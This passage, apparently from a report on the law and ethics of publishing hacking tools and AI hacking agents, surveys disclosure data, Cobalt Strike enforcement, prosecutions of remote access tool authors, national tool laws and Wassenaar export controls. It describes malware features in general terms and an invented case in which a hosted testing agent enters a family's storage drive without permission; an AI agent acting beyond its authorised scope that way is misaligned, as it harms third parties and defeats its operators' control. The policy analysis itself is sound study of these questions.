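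Later attackers, however, reach most of the victims. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who used records from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, after which the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. The 312 days are a good reason to publish flaws, because secrecy had protected only the attackers. The surge is a good reason to wait before adding a working exploit, because the later attackers are many and they reach people who patch slowly. A dental clinic is much more likely to patch slowly than a bank.

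Meanwhile, more people are writing exploits, and they are publishing them faster. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) found that GitHub has been the main place for publishing exploits since 2018, and that the first exploit now appears there sooner after a flaw is published. In 2025 VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for that year's flaws. Much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

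### Releasing a capability to a few

In 2019 both camps were guessing about the effects of restricted release, because nobody had tried it on a large scale with a tool defenders badly wanted. In April 2026 Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds flaws and writes exploits with little help, only to a small group of large American firms. Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms excluded.

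The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%, because the firms found and published many more flaws that attackers never used. The number of exploited flaws didn't change. Finding the extra flaws is still useful, since attackers might have found some of them later, but it doesn't show that customers suffered fewer break-ins. Chinese firms are also an awkward comparison, because investigators tend to notice attacks on their products later.

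The result weakens the claim that defenders can learn only if everyone gets the tool, but it supports the complaint that restriction favours insiders. Independent researchers had no access. Mosk estimates that someone who had previously worked only on the chosen firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This shift may even have done some good, since fewer people had examined the other companies' code. The small organisations in Bejtlich's argument benefited only if they used the chosen firms' software and installed the patches.

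### Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that testers use to imitate a patient intruder. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a computer the tester has already entered and carries out instructions sent remotely. According to the 2019 reply to Thompson, the seller checked its buyers and refused some foreign customers, but most of the Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running cracked copies, whose licence checks someone had disabled. The writer concluded that restricted release doesn't work, because criminals need only one leaked copy, however many customers the seller vets.

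Selling the program did leave its owner with legal rights to enforce. In April 2023 the owner, Fortra, together with Microsoft and a security group for the health sector, won a US court order against the servers that ran cracked copies, partly on copyright grounds. In June 2024 police from several countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, acted against the copies in Operation Morpheus. Europol said investigators had reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and that 593 were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years.

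Fortra has an interest in good news about its own product, but Mandiant's casework is consistent with its account. Help Net Security reports that Beacon appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and in 2% in 2025. Beacon had been the malware Mandiant's investigators found most often for five years before it dropped to fourth place.

It is uncertain how much of this the lawsuit and the police achieved. The comparison starts in 2021, well before the court order, and security products had already had years of improvement at detecting Beacon. Criminals could also switch to similar free programs, such as Sliver, Mythic and Havoc, so fewer copies of Cobalt Strike may not mean fewer intrusions. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Paul Litvak (2020) tried to track attackers' use of free code by deriving recognisable patterns from dozens of free offensive code libraries and searching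 a large malware database for them. He found many previously unknown links between attackers and public code, and concluded that more and more attackers were getting their tools this way. The method can only find groups whose malware someone has already collected, and it can't show what those groups would have done without the free code.

Cobalt Strike is the best-documented case of a publisher acting against misuse after release. Its owner, Fortra, could get a court order because it had never given people the right to copy the program. An open-source licence grants that right. Autumn-27 could stop distributing ARTEX, but it had no similar order to use against people who kept copies.

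### Researchers' fear of lawsuits

Fortra and Microsoft's court case targeted pirates, but many researchers worry about being taken to court themselves. The figure they usually cite comes from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which convened companies, researchers and civil society groups in 2015 to discuss how people report software flaws. One of the working groups surveyed 414 researchers, and NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that 60% of them cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw.

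The word "might" matters because 92% of the same people said they generally took part in some form of coordinated disclosure. The working group concluded that fear of legal action made researchers hesitate more than it stopped them. When researchers did go straight to the public, they mostly did so because communication with the maker had broken down, and more than a quarter had published a flaw after the maker missed a deadline. The working group recruited people through the press, social media and personal contacts, and warned that its sample probably leaned towards people who already knew about disclosure.

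More recent evidence suggests that the fear has some basis. In *Under Pressure* (2026), a pilot survey of security researchers and journalists, 69% of respondents said they or their employer had been threatened with legal action, though people who have been threatened may be more likely to answer such a survey. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, argues from the NTIA figures that companies should not use the language of criminal law in disclosure disputes, after Microsoft used it against a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse.

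Neither survey covered the publication of attack tools. Reporting a software flaw to the maker helps the maker, and a law could protect that without protecting the public release of an AI hacking agent. Still, a vague duty on publishers would probably deter the wrong people first. In the 2026 survey, 74% of researchers put their names on their work. They have employers and reputations to lose, while someone who publishes under a username can ignore the duty or switch to another username.

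### What the professional codes cover

Professional bodies could in principle settle what the law leaves vague. ISC2, which awards the widely held CISSP certificate, requires members to protect society and its infrastructure, act honourably and legally, serve clients competently and advance the profession. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computer scientists, tells members in its code to avoid harm and, if well-meant work causes harm, to undo or reduce it as far as possible. CREST, which accredits testing companies, deals mainly with how members carry out work for clients.

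None of these codes of ethics has a specific rule on publishing an attack tool. A complaint about a reckless release would have to rest on a general duty, such as protecting society, which people on both sides of the 2019 dispute sincerely believed they were doing. The detailed guidance covers other subjects. The handbook by Scarfone and colleagues explains how to get permission for a test and stay within its limits, and two international standards, ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111, cover how companies should receive and handle reports of flaws.

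So the profession's rules apply much more to the hosted company in the invented case than to the volunteer. When the company's agent strayed onto the family's storage drive, it broke the most basic rule of testing. An accredited company could face a complaint and lose business. The clinic may have no professional body to complain to, because the criminal belongs to none and the volunteer may not either. If the volunteer does hold a certificate, the certifying body can do no more than revoke it.

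Universities have one advantage here, since someone else reads a paper before it appears and can ask questions about the tool. Happe and Cito's review of language-model hacking prototypes mentions an ethics board only once, which suggests that this scrutiny is limited. The review started from two early prototypes and followed citations forward, so it covers academic work reasonably well but does not cover commercial tools.

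The most common justification for publishing, given for 60% of the prototypes, was that defenders need to prepare. However, only three papers gave concrete advice on detecting the tool or suggested fixes for what it found. In 20% of the papers, including some that also gave the first reason, the writers said their prototype wasn't yet sophisticated enough for real-world use. Among them, Singer and colleagues wrote that their system's handful of exploits limited the harm it could do, but they also reported that it fully succeeded in five of ten simulated multistage attacks and at least partly succeeded in nine.

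The researchers disagreed about release much as Thompson and the critics had. Fang and colleagues withheld their code because they thought releasing it would do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues published theirs, arguing that nobody can check or build on results they can't reproduce. In 2025, Happe and Cito sided with publication, reasoning that an agent is more like a general attack tool than an exploit for a single flaw, so the customs for general tools should apply.

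### When the user needs no skill

Those customs developed when tools needed a competent user, and Fussell thinks that has changed. Six years ago, a less experienced attacker who read about a technique still had to set up a laboratory, debug failures and practise, which gave defenders a head start. Language models trained on the same public articles now do much of that work. This bears directly on the dispute over capability and opportunity, because turning a description of an attack into a working one has become much easier. Withholding a tool achieves less if a model can rebuild it from the author's conference talk.

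AI agents strengthen part of the case for release, the argument that free tools help the weakest organisations. That argument was hard to believe while those organisations had nobody who could run the tools. Penetration tests are expensive, and an agent that needs no expert could give a small clinic its first one. The clinic would still need someone to fix what the agent found, but that is a smaller obstacle than before.

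The claim that attackers will build their own tools anyway is still true of skilled groups, but not of people who can attack only with an agent's help. Caudill asked whether a tool makes a big difference to an attacker of average skill. The answer used to vary by tool, but a capable agent nearly always makes a big difference, unless equally good agents are already available for free.

Bejtlich's argument about costs also becomes stronger, because the agent saves intruders the work of carrying out the attack as well as the cost of development. The reply that popular tools are easy to recognise becomes somewhat weaker, because an agent can vary its steps between runs and leave fewer fixed patterns to search for.

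Figures from early 2026 show no surge in attacks so far. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication in the first half of the year, about as many as in the same period in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. But the data stops at the end of June, and ARTEX came out in July. The data also measures how many flaws attackers use, not how many victims they reach, so it would hardly change if an agent broke into hundreds of organisations through old, well-known weaknesses.

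Fussell expects serious work to move into private groups, where people know one another and keep their methods out of the next model's training data. Skilled professionals would regain some of their lead, and newcomers would find it harder to learn. Small organisations would depend even more on what those groups chose to share.

Bejtlich made a more modest request, that authors publish a way to detect a tool when they publish the tool itself. For an AI hacking agent, this could include a label in its network traffic, like the one that has helped the FBI identify ARTEX. Skilled attackers can remove such a label, but the users who most need the agent's help are the least likely to know it is there. The label would therefore work best against attackers who are dangerous only because of the agent.

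## Prosecutions of people who wrote hacking tools

People who write hacking tools can go to prison even if they never touch a victim's computer, and American courts have sentenced several such people. Some of them sold remote access tools, which let someone control one computer from another. Support staff use similar programs every day. Selling them is legal in the United States (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018), so these cases depended on what the author wanted buyers to do with them.

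### NanoCore

Taylor Huddleston, a self-taught programmer from Arkansas, began writing NanoCore in late 2012 and sold it for $25. Someone who installed it on a Windows computer could watch the screen, open files, record keystrokes, download stored passwords and turn on the webcam. In The Daily Beast's *FBI Arrests Hacker Who Hacked No One*, published before he pleaded guilty, Huddleston said he had hoped to sell it to schools, technical support firms and worried parents.

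Huddleston launched NanoCore on HackForums, which had more than three million registered users and where he had gone for help when he was learning to program. Beginners there also traded advice on breaking into computers, and many of his customers wanted NanoCore for that. Huddleston posted that NanoCore was not malware and that he did not permit illegal use. He used Net Seal, another of his products, which let software sellers control who could run their programs, to switch off the copies of buyers he caught hacking. At one point he removed the features that stole passwords and recorded keystrokes, and customers complained. Hackers broke the copy protection and passed around free versions, and attacks jumped each time a new one appeared.

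Prosecutors charged the developer of NanoCore with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting computer intrusions, saying he had designed it so that its users could commit illegal intrusions. HackForums appears eight times in the indictment. The charges also covered Net Seal, which other sellers on the forum paid to use. According to the indictment, as quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2017), Net Seal customers made more than 25,000 payments. At least 1,000 of these came from Zachary Shames, a student who had already pleaded guilty to selling a keylogger. More than 3,000 people used the keylogger on over 16,000 computers.

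Huddleston replied that Net Seal kept criminals out because it logged users' addresses and could block them. Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security company Flashpoint, pointed out that Net Seal was also a payment system. She said forum sellers valued anyone who could get payments through, because PayPal kept suspending their accounts.

In July 2017 Huddleston pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting. According to the Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2017), he admitted that he intended people to use his products maliciously. KrebsOnSecurity reports that prosecutors had presented Skype logs in which he routinely helped buyers work out how to secretly get into other people's computers. Before the plea, he had told The Daily Beast that the FBI probably expected to find such conversations on his computer, found none, and charged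 him anyway.

The creator of the NanoCore RAT faced up to ten years in prison. In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months, followed by two years of supervised release, according to SecurityWeek's *NanoCore RAT Creator Sentenced to Prison*. The number of victims is uncertain. The Department of Justice's *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) gives more than 100,000 computers, but the announcement of the plea gave tens of thousands. Both figures include failed attempts to infect a computer.

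Huddleston's public warnings and cancelled licences did not protect him from conviction once prosecutors had the private chats. The case is a weak precedent, though, because he pleaded guilty and no jury weighed the warnings against the chats. A defendant facing ten years has reasons to plead guilty that have little to do with the merits. His admission also covered both products, so it is unclear whether selling NanoCore alone, on the same forum with the same warnings, would have been enough to convict him. While the case was still open, Mark Rumold of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that no precise set of facts marks where a lawful sale becomes a criminal conspiracy.

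### LuminosityLink and Kronos

Colton Grubbs of Kentucky sold a similar program, LuminosityLink, on the same forum from May 2015 under the name "KFC Watermelon". The Department of Justice's *Stanford Man Sentenced to 30 Months for Computer Intrusion Crimes* reports that he charged $39.99 and admitted selling to more than 6,000 customers. Europol counted more than 8,600. Grubbs admitted knowing that some buyers would use the program to control victims' computers without consent, and he helped them do so in posts and group chats. According to the indictment, he also recruited others to answer buyers' questions on Skype about getting into computers undetected.

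When Grubbs learned that the FBI was about to search his apartment, he hid a phone and removed the hard drives from his computer. Three days later he moved 114 bitcoin to new addresses. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to access computers unlawfully, conspiracy to launder money, and removing property to prevent its seizure. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison and forfeited the bitcoin, which was then worth more than $725,000.

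Marcus Hutchins, a British programmer, had much less room to argue that his software was dual-use. He wrote two programs, UPAS Kit and Kronos, which stole passwords and banking details from infected computers. According to the *Plea Agreement* (2019) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, a partner known as "Vinny" advertised and sold the programs, and the two agreed to share the profits. An advertisement for UPAS Kit promised that it would install silently without alerting antivirus software. Hutchins told a contact that he expected to make about $100,000 a year from Kronos, then complained that he had made only $8,000 from five sales. He wouldn't sell it himself because that was "too risky", but he sent a copy to someone in California who he knew was using malware to steal personal information.

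The contact Hutchins confided in was an FBI source, and other sources in Wisconsin had bought the programs. He lived in Britain throughout, so an author can face trial in a country where people only downloaded the software.

Prosecutors charged Hutchins with ten counts but dropped eight when he pleaded guilty to two. After writing the malware, he had become famous for stopping WannaCry, a computer worm that spread around the world in May 2017. KrebsOnSecurity (2019) reports that the judge considered this far more consequential than the malware. Hutchins served no further time, only a year of supervised release (Associated Press, 2019). The light sentence therefore reflects what he did after writing the programs, so other people who write such programs can't count on similar leniency.

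### From the user's crime to the author

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act mainly punishes people who enter or damage computers without authorisation. It has no general offence of writing a program that can do so. To charge a program's author, prosecutors use two doctrines that apply across federal criminal law.

Aiding and abetting makes a helper guilty of someone else's crime. David Bukoski ran a service that knocked websites offline for paying customers, and his plea agreement, published by the Department of Justice, lists the elements of aiding and abetting. Another person must have committed the offence, which in his case was deliberately damaging a computer. The defendant must have knowingly and intentionally helped with it or brought it about, and must have acted before the crime was complete, with the knowledge and intention of helping someone commit it.

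Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. Under the elements in Hutchins's plea, the conspiracy must have existed, the defendant must have knowingly joined it, intending to advance it, and one member must have taken some step towards its goal. Because nobody has to succeed in breaking into anything, the charge suits cases in which police know the seller well but can't identify the victims.

For both, knowing that some buyers are criminals is generally not enough. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join a conspiracy just by making the sales. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a company that had sold huge quantities of morphine to a country doctor. Morphine was a restricted drug and the company had encouraged him to buy more, so a jury could infer that it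 shared his purpose.

Anyone may lawfully give away an AI hacking agent, as with sugar, but it is more like morphine in what an unskilled buyer can do with it. A more recent case, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), helps authors. Mexico argued that American gunmakers were helping traffickers by continuing to supply dealers they knew to be selling illegally. The Court unanimously held that this was not aiding and abetting, which requires active participation and not just a failure to stop other people's crimes. An author who answers a criminal's questions about using a tool is therefore in a worse legal position than one who knows that many criminals use it and does nothing.

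Hutchins pleaded guilty to the one offence in American law aimed at a kind of tool. It is a crime to advertise a device if the seller "knew or had reason to know" that its design makes it primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. This can cover a seller who never thought about the matter but should have. However, the offence applies only to devices that are mainly for eavesdropping. Kronos qualified because it captured what victims typed into their browsers. A general hacking agent finds and exploits weaknesses, and interception is at most one thing it might do afterwards.

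### The authors nobody charged

American prosecutors have not charged the developers of Metasploit or Mimikatz, though criminals have used both for years. Nor have they charged the companies behind TeamViewer and VNC, commercial remote access programs that hackers also abuse. Huddleston called this a double standard that favours corporations.

The software's features don't explain the difference. NanoCore did much the same things as some commercial products, and Mimikatz, which extracts passwords, is more plainly an attack tool than a remote access tool, which controls a computer from a distance. Anthony Kasza, a researcher at Palo Alto Networks, told The Daily Beast that the features of remote access tools are neither malicious nor benign in themselves, and that everything depends on intent.

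The programmers who were charged had dealings with particular criminals. Huddleston and Grubbs coached buyers, and Hutchins supplied a man after discussing the man's crimes with him. According to KrebsOnSecurity, prosecutors treat a remote access tool as a trojan, a program for secretly controlling a victim's computer, when the seller advertises it for hacking and helps buyers hide it from security software. Stealth is a useful indicator because an administrator managing an office's computers seldom needs to hide from its antivirus. It is a worse indicator for penetration testing tools, since testers do need to imitate intruders who hide.

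Payment also matters, although neither aiding nor conspiracy requires it, because it gives the author a stake in the buyers' success and leaves records. Nixon observed that Huddleston's business could not have made nearly as much money on a forum without criminals. Authors who give software away have no such motive and usually no customers to coach, which may be the main reason that prosecutors have left free projects alone so far.

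The comparison is flawed because it uses only cases that prosecutors brought, and they bring cases they can prove against defendants they can find. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, saw the NanoCore case as part of a trend of charging easily identified people in place of anonymous users. Prosecutors may also want an author's help, and an author with no customer list has less to offer. Michael Hogue, who helped create a remote access tool called Blackshades, received probation after cooperating with investigators, who went on to round up about 100 of its users. Such cases also occur outside the United States. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Canadian authorities charged the developer of Orcus, another remote access tool, in 2019.

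### Good-faith research

Since May 2022, the Department of Justice has instructed federal prosecutors to decline a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The department says this was its first such instruction. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, borrows a definition from copyright rules. Good-faith research means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using what is learned primarily to make that kind of device or service safer. Finding a flaw in order to extort the owner doesn't qualify.

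The definition covers people who access a computer, so it protects someone who probes a company's website without permission, finds a hole and reports it. It doesn't cover someone who writes a hacking agent and uploads it, because they haven't accessed anyone else's computer. They may not need its protection, since writing the agent isn't an offence under the Act. But if prosecutors accuse them of aiding a user's break-in, the policy gives them no clear defence, because nobody could call the break-in research.

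Even researchers get limited protection. The chapter says it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. It does not bind state or foreign prosecutors and does not cover the wiretapping law that Hutchins broke. A company can still sue a researcher or ask the police to investigate, as Microsoft threatened to do in the Nightmare Eclipse dispute.

The same chapter also bars prosecutors from bringing a case just because someone broke a website's terms of service. But if the owner later withdraws permission in an unambiguous written notice, the department treats any further access as unauthorised. This rule matters to operators of hosted agents because it applies as soon as they have received and understood the notice.

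### Publishing code and the Tornado Cash trial

The most closely watched American prosecution of software developers concerns Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pools people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily match a withdrawal to its deposit. Prosecutors accused Roman Storm, one of its founders, of helping to launder more than $1 billion. In August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on conspiracy to launder money or conspiracy to violate sanctions (Mayer Brown, *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict*, 2025).

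Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges, which carry up to 40 years in prison. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) gives the retrial date as 26 April 2027. Storm has asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, and she had not ruled by late August 2026. The DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency industry advocacy group, notes that his existing conviction carries up to five years and that he has yet to be sentenced.

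In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the part of the charge about failing to register with the Treasury and relied instead on a clause that covers moving money the defendant knows to be criminal. Storm's conviction can therefore rest on knowledge of what users are doing, which makes it relevant beyond finance. Mayer Brown nevertheless reads the verdict as a warning to developers to check whether their business needs a licence. The charges that split the jury are closer to the NanoCore case, since they depend on whether Storm agreed to help launder money or evade sanctions.

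The trial did not establish that publishing code is a crime. Prosecutors argued that Storm and his partners ran a business, with a website that most customers used and a share in the profits. Before the trial, Failla rejected the defence that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the charges. Courts generally accept that code can be speech, but they treat what it does when it runs as conduct, which the government has more freedom to regulate. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that the department would stop approving new charges of this kind over truly decentralised software whose developers never control users' money.

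Storm's lawyers have since cited a Supreme Court ruling that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. It is a copyright case, so it doesn't bind Failla on criminal conspiracy, but its reasoning is similar to that of the gun case. Storm also complained of a double standard. Court documents show that Chainalysis, which helped the government trace the money, had earned fees in 2022 by processing Tornado Cash withdrawals.

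A Dutch court took a stricter view in May 2024, when it convicted another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. It held that he could not avoid responsibility by pointing to the automatic operation of software he had helped design to conceal where money came from. Pertsev appealed.

Once someone has downloaded an AI hacking agent, its author runs nothing and earns nothing from the user's attacks, which is an important difference from Tornado Cash. The hosting company in the invented case looks more like Storm, because it operates the service, charges for it and could notice what customers do.

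### Laws aimed at the tools

Unlike the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the laws of many countries make it a crime to publish certain tools. These laws are usually modelled on Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States has also joined. Article 6 requires states to punish people who make, sell or distribute a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise between covering only programs with no lawful use, which would have made the offence almost impossible to prove, and covering every program that criminals might use. They also required that the person intend somebody to commit a crime with the program.

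Article 6 also imposes no liability where the purpose is not criminal, such as the authorised testing or protection of a system. States may opt out of most of the article. The United States did so for programs that damage data or disrupt systems, which helps explain why its prosecutors still rely on aiding and conspiracy charges.

| Law | Which tools | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intent that someone commit a crime with it |
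| EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7 | The same | The same, and it must be direct intent |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(1) | Any program or data | Intent that someone use it for a computer offence |
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A(2) | Any program or data, if supplied or offered | Belief that someone is likely to use it that way |
| German criminal code, section 202c | Programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data | Intent, including conscious acceptance, to prepare such a crime |
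| Chinese Criminal Law, Article 285 | Programs made specially for intrusion | Knowing what kind of program it is |
| Chinese Criminal Law, Article 285 | Any program | Knowing that the recipient is committing an intrusion |

Under the EU directive, direct intent means that the author wants the crime to happen or knows that it will. According to the directive's preamble, legislators added the direct intent requirement to avoid criminalising people who produce tools for testing security. An author who only foresees that somebody may misuse a tool has not committed the EU offence.

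Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act is wider. Anyone who supplies a program "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer offence commits a crime, even if they don't want it used that way, and can be jailed for up to two years. The section has no exception for testing. Parliament left prosecutors to set the limits. Crown Prosecution Service guidance tells them to consider whether the program was developed purely for crime, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how widely it is used lawfully. Those questions were easy to answer in the case of Goncalo Esteves, who was sentenced to two years in 2018 for selling services that tested and disguised malware. They would be much harder to answer for a capable, free hacking agent, and the guidance can change without a vote in Parliament.

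Section 202c of the German criminal code worried the country's security industry when it took effect in 2007, because it covers programs "whose purpose" is a data crime but does not specify whose purpose counts. A security company's director, a university teacher and a computer user challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the court dismissed their complaints as inadmissible because the law did not put them at risk. It held that a program's suitability for crime is not enough, and that the section applies only if the program's author wrote or altered it intending it to be used for such a crime and that intention shows outwardly, for instance in its design or advertising. The director's staff also handled real malware, but the court added that working with a client's consent is not preparing a crime.

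Under this reading, the author's advertising can matter as much as the code. A German court would be uncertain about NanoCore's purpose from its design, while Hutchins's advertisement would probably settle the question. People who copy a tool benefit somewhat from the author's innocence, because a copier's harmful intent doesn't give an innocent program a criminal purpose unless the copier changes the program.

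Under Chinese law, liability depends more on what the tool can do. A 2011 interpretation by the country's highest court and highest prosecution office treats a program as made specially for intrusion if it can get past security measures and take data or control without authorisation, which most penetration testing tools can do. The offence must be serious to be a crime, but supplying the tool to 20 people or earning 5,000 yuan (about $700) from it is enough. A free project on GitHub can pass 20 downloads in an hour. The usual punishment is up to three years in prison, or up to seven in especially serious cases. Rules from 2021 also forbid publishing programs made specially to exploit flaws for harmful purposes, and require anyone who publishes a flaw to publish a fix or precaution at the same time. Chinese law could affect ARTEX, whose developer is Chinese, but much would depend on whether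 a court accepted that a tool meant for authorised tests was made specially for intrusion.

### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently moved to protect security researchers, but mostly by excusing access to systems. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 to exempt researchers who look for flaws in the public interest, take no more than they need and report promptly. That same month, Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and share flaws within certain safeguards. A German bill from 2024 would have exempted access meant to find and report a flaw, but it lapsed when the government collapsed. The next coalition promised in 2025 to clarify the law on security research.

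None of these measures would clearly help someone who uploads a general hacking agent, because that person has no flaw to report and has entered no system. Britain's proposal matters most to publishers because section 3A has the lowest threshold for liability of the European laws above. A defence limited to the offence of unauthorised access would not apply to section 3A.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which dozens of states signed in Hanoi in October 2025, repeats the Budapest rule on tools almost word for word, including the exception for authorised testing. It will extend the rule to countries that never joined the Budapest treaty, whose courts may be less inclined to read "primarily" narrowly.

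In the United States, the change has been in enforcement. An executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order targets users and created no new crime, but it also refers to all other applicable federal criminal laws. These include the law on aiding and abetting, which could apply to a tool's author, and investigations of users tend to turn up messages with the author.

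### The volunteer and the company under these laws

In the invented case, an American prosecutor would have difficulty using either doctrine against the volunteer. The volunteer had no agreement with the criminal who attacked the clinic, so there was no conspiracy, and the volunteer did not intend to help with the attack. The notice about permission supports this only if the volunteer's behaviour matches it, as the NanoCore case showed. If somebody had asked on the project's page how to keep the agent hidden inside a clinic's network, and the volunteer had explained, the case would begin to resemble Grubbs's.

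The Budapest rule and the EU directive would not apply to the volunteer either, as long as the agent really was written for testing. The result should be the same in Germany, unless the project's page boasted about breaking into other people's systems.

Britain is less safe for the volunteer, who might sincerely hope that nobody misuses the agent and still believe that somebody will. Suppose one download in a thousand goes to a person who will attack someone with it, and that the downloads are independent. Any single download is almost certainly harmless, but the chance of at least one misuse is about 63% after 1,000 downloads and above 99% after 5,000. The volunteer is innocent if "likely" applies to each act of supply, but nearly every author of a popular agent is guilty if it applies to the program as a whole. The second reading would make most of the security profession criminals, so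 a court would probably avoid it, but the section's wording doesn't rule it out. People who kept distributing ARTEX after the bank attacks would find it harder to rely on the first reading, because the risk was public by then.

In China the volunteer would have to argue that a tool able to bypass security measures was not made specially for intrusion. The notice would help somewhat, but the number of downloads would count against the volunteer.

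The hosted company has a different problem, because its agent entered the family's storage drive without permission. But the main access offences require someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and neither the company nor the accountants knew the agent would enter the drive. One American offence punishes reckless damage, but only after an intentional, unauthorised access. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. For a single accident, the family would probably get nothing from a criminal court.

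The company's logs would matter more if a customer signed a false form and pointed the agent at a rival's network. A deceived company has not knowingly helped anyone. But if its staff noticed that the target belonged to somebody else and then helped the customer get past an obstacle, they would be doing what Grubbs did, and the logs would provide a better record of it. The volunteer keeps no logs, so investigators would have to work from whatever messages the volunteer and strangers had exchanged.

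## The Wassenaar export control on intrusion software

Export law depends first on the tool, its destination and its recipient, whereas most of the criminal laws above depend on what the tool's author wanted or knew. Officials extended export law to hacking software because companies were selling spyware to governments. The rules they wrote for those companies now determine whether the publisher of an AI hacking agent needs a licence to export it.

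### How spyware got onto the list

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 42 members, including the United States, Britain, India, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus. China and Israel are not members, although Israel applies the group's list of dual-use goods.

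The arrangement issues no licences. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, members change the lists by consensus, and each state then has a good deal of discretion in how it writes the changes into its own law. The lists cover transfers of an item, not its development, possession or use.

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls aimed at spyware such as FinFisher. The legal website Just Security reports that FinFisher's parent company marketed it to secret police agencies, telling them that it exploited weaknesses in software updates to install itself covertly. NSO Group, the Israeli company that WhatsApp later sued, sells the same kind of product.

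The members first defined intrusion software as a program specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The program must also extract data, change system or user data, or alter another program so that it runs outside instructions. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which keeps a program from affecting the rest of the machine.

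Many exploits fit this definition, and controlling all of them would have been unworkable. *Changes made to the lists*, a set of slides on the Wassenaar controls, explains that each piece of intrusion software is different and that anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border might be breaking export law. The members therefore left intrusion software itself off the list and controlled the systems and programs that produce, operate or deliver it, and the technology for developing it. In export law, technology means the specific technical information needed to develop, produce or use something.

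Access Now, a digital rights group, wrote that the controls had "proven to be controversial and poorly understood", partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the list of controlled items. Anyone who read only the definition would naturally conclude that exploits needed a licence.

### The American proposal of 2015

The EU added the new entries to its own list in 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of dual-use goods, published a draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost none of the usual exceptions. BIS would normally have refused licences for products that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence on a machine,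 and could have demanded the relevant source code from applicants.

BIS listed penetration testing products among the items it meant to control. It also stated that technology for developing intrusion software included proprietary research on how to exploit computers. A researcher who had found a flaw in a foreign company's product could therefore have needed a licence to explain privately to that company how an exploit for the flaw worked. American export law also treats showing controlled source code or technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so a security team with foreign members could have needed licences for conversations in its own office.

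Time was a further problem, since Project Zero's seven-day deadline for flaws already under attack leaves little room for a licence application.

BIS expected to soften the rule's effect by issuing broad licences to certain users and destinations. It said most of the products already needed some form of review because they contained encryption. But it admitted that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS", and asked companies how many more licence applications they would have to make.

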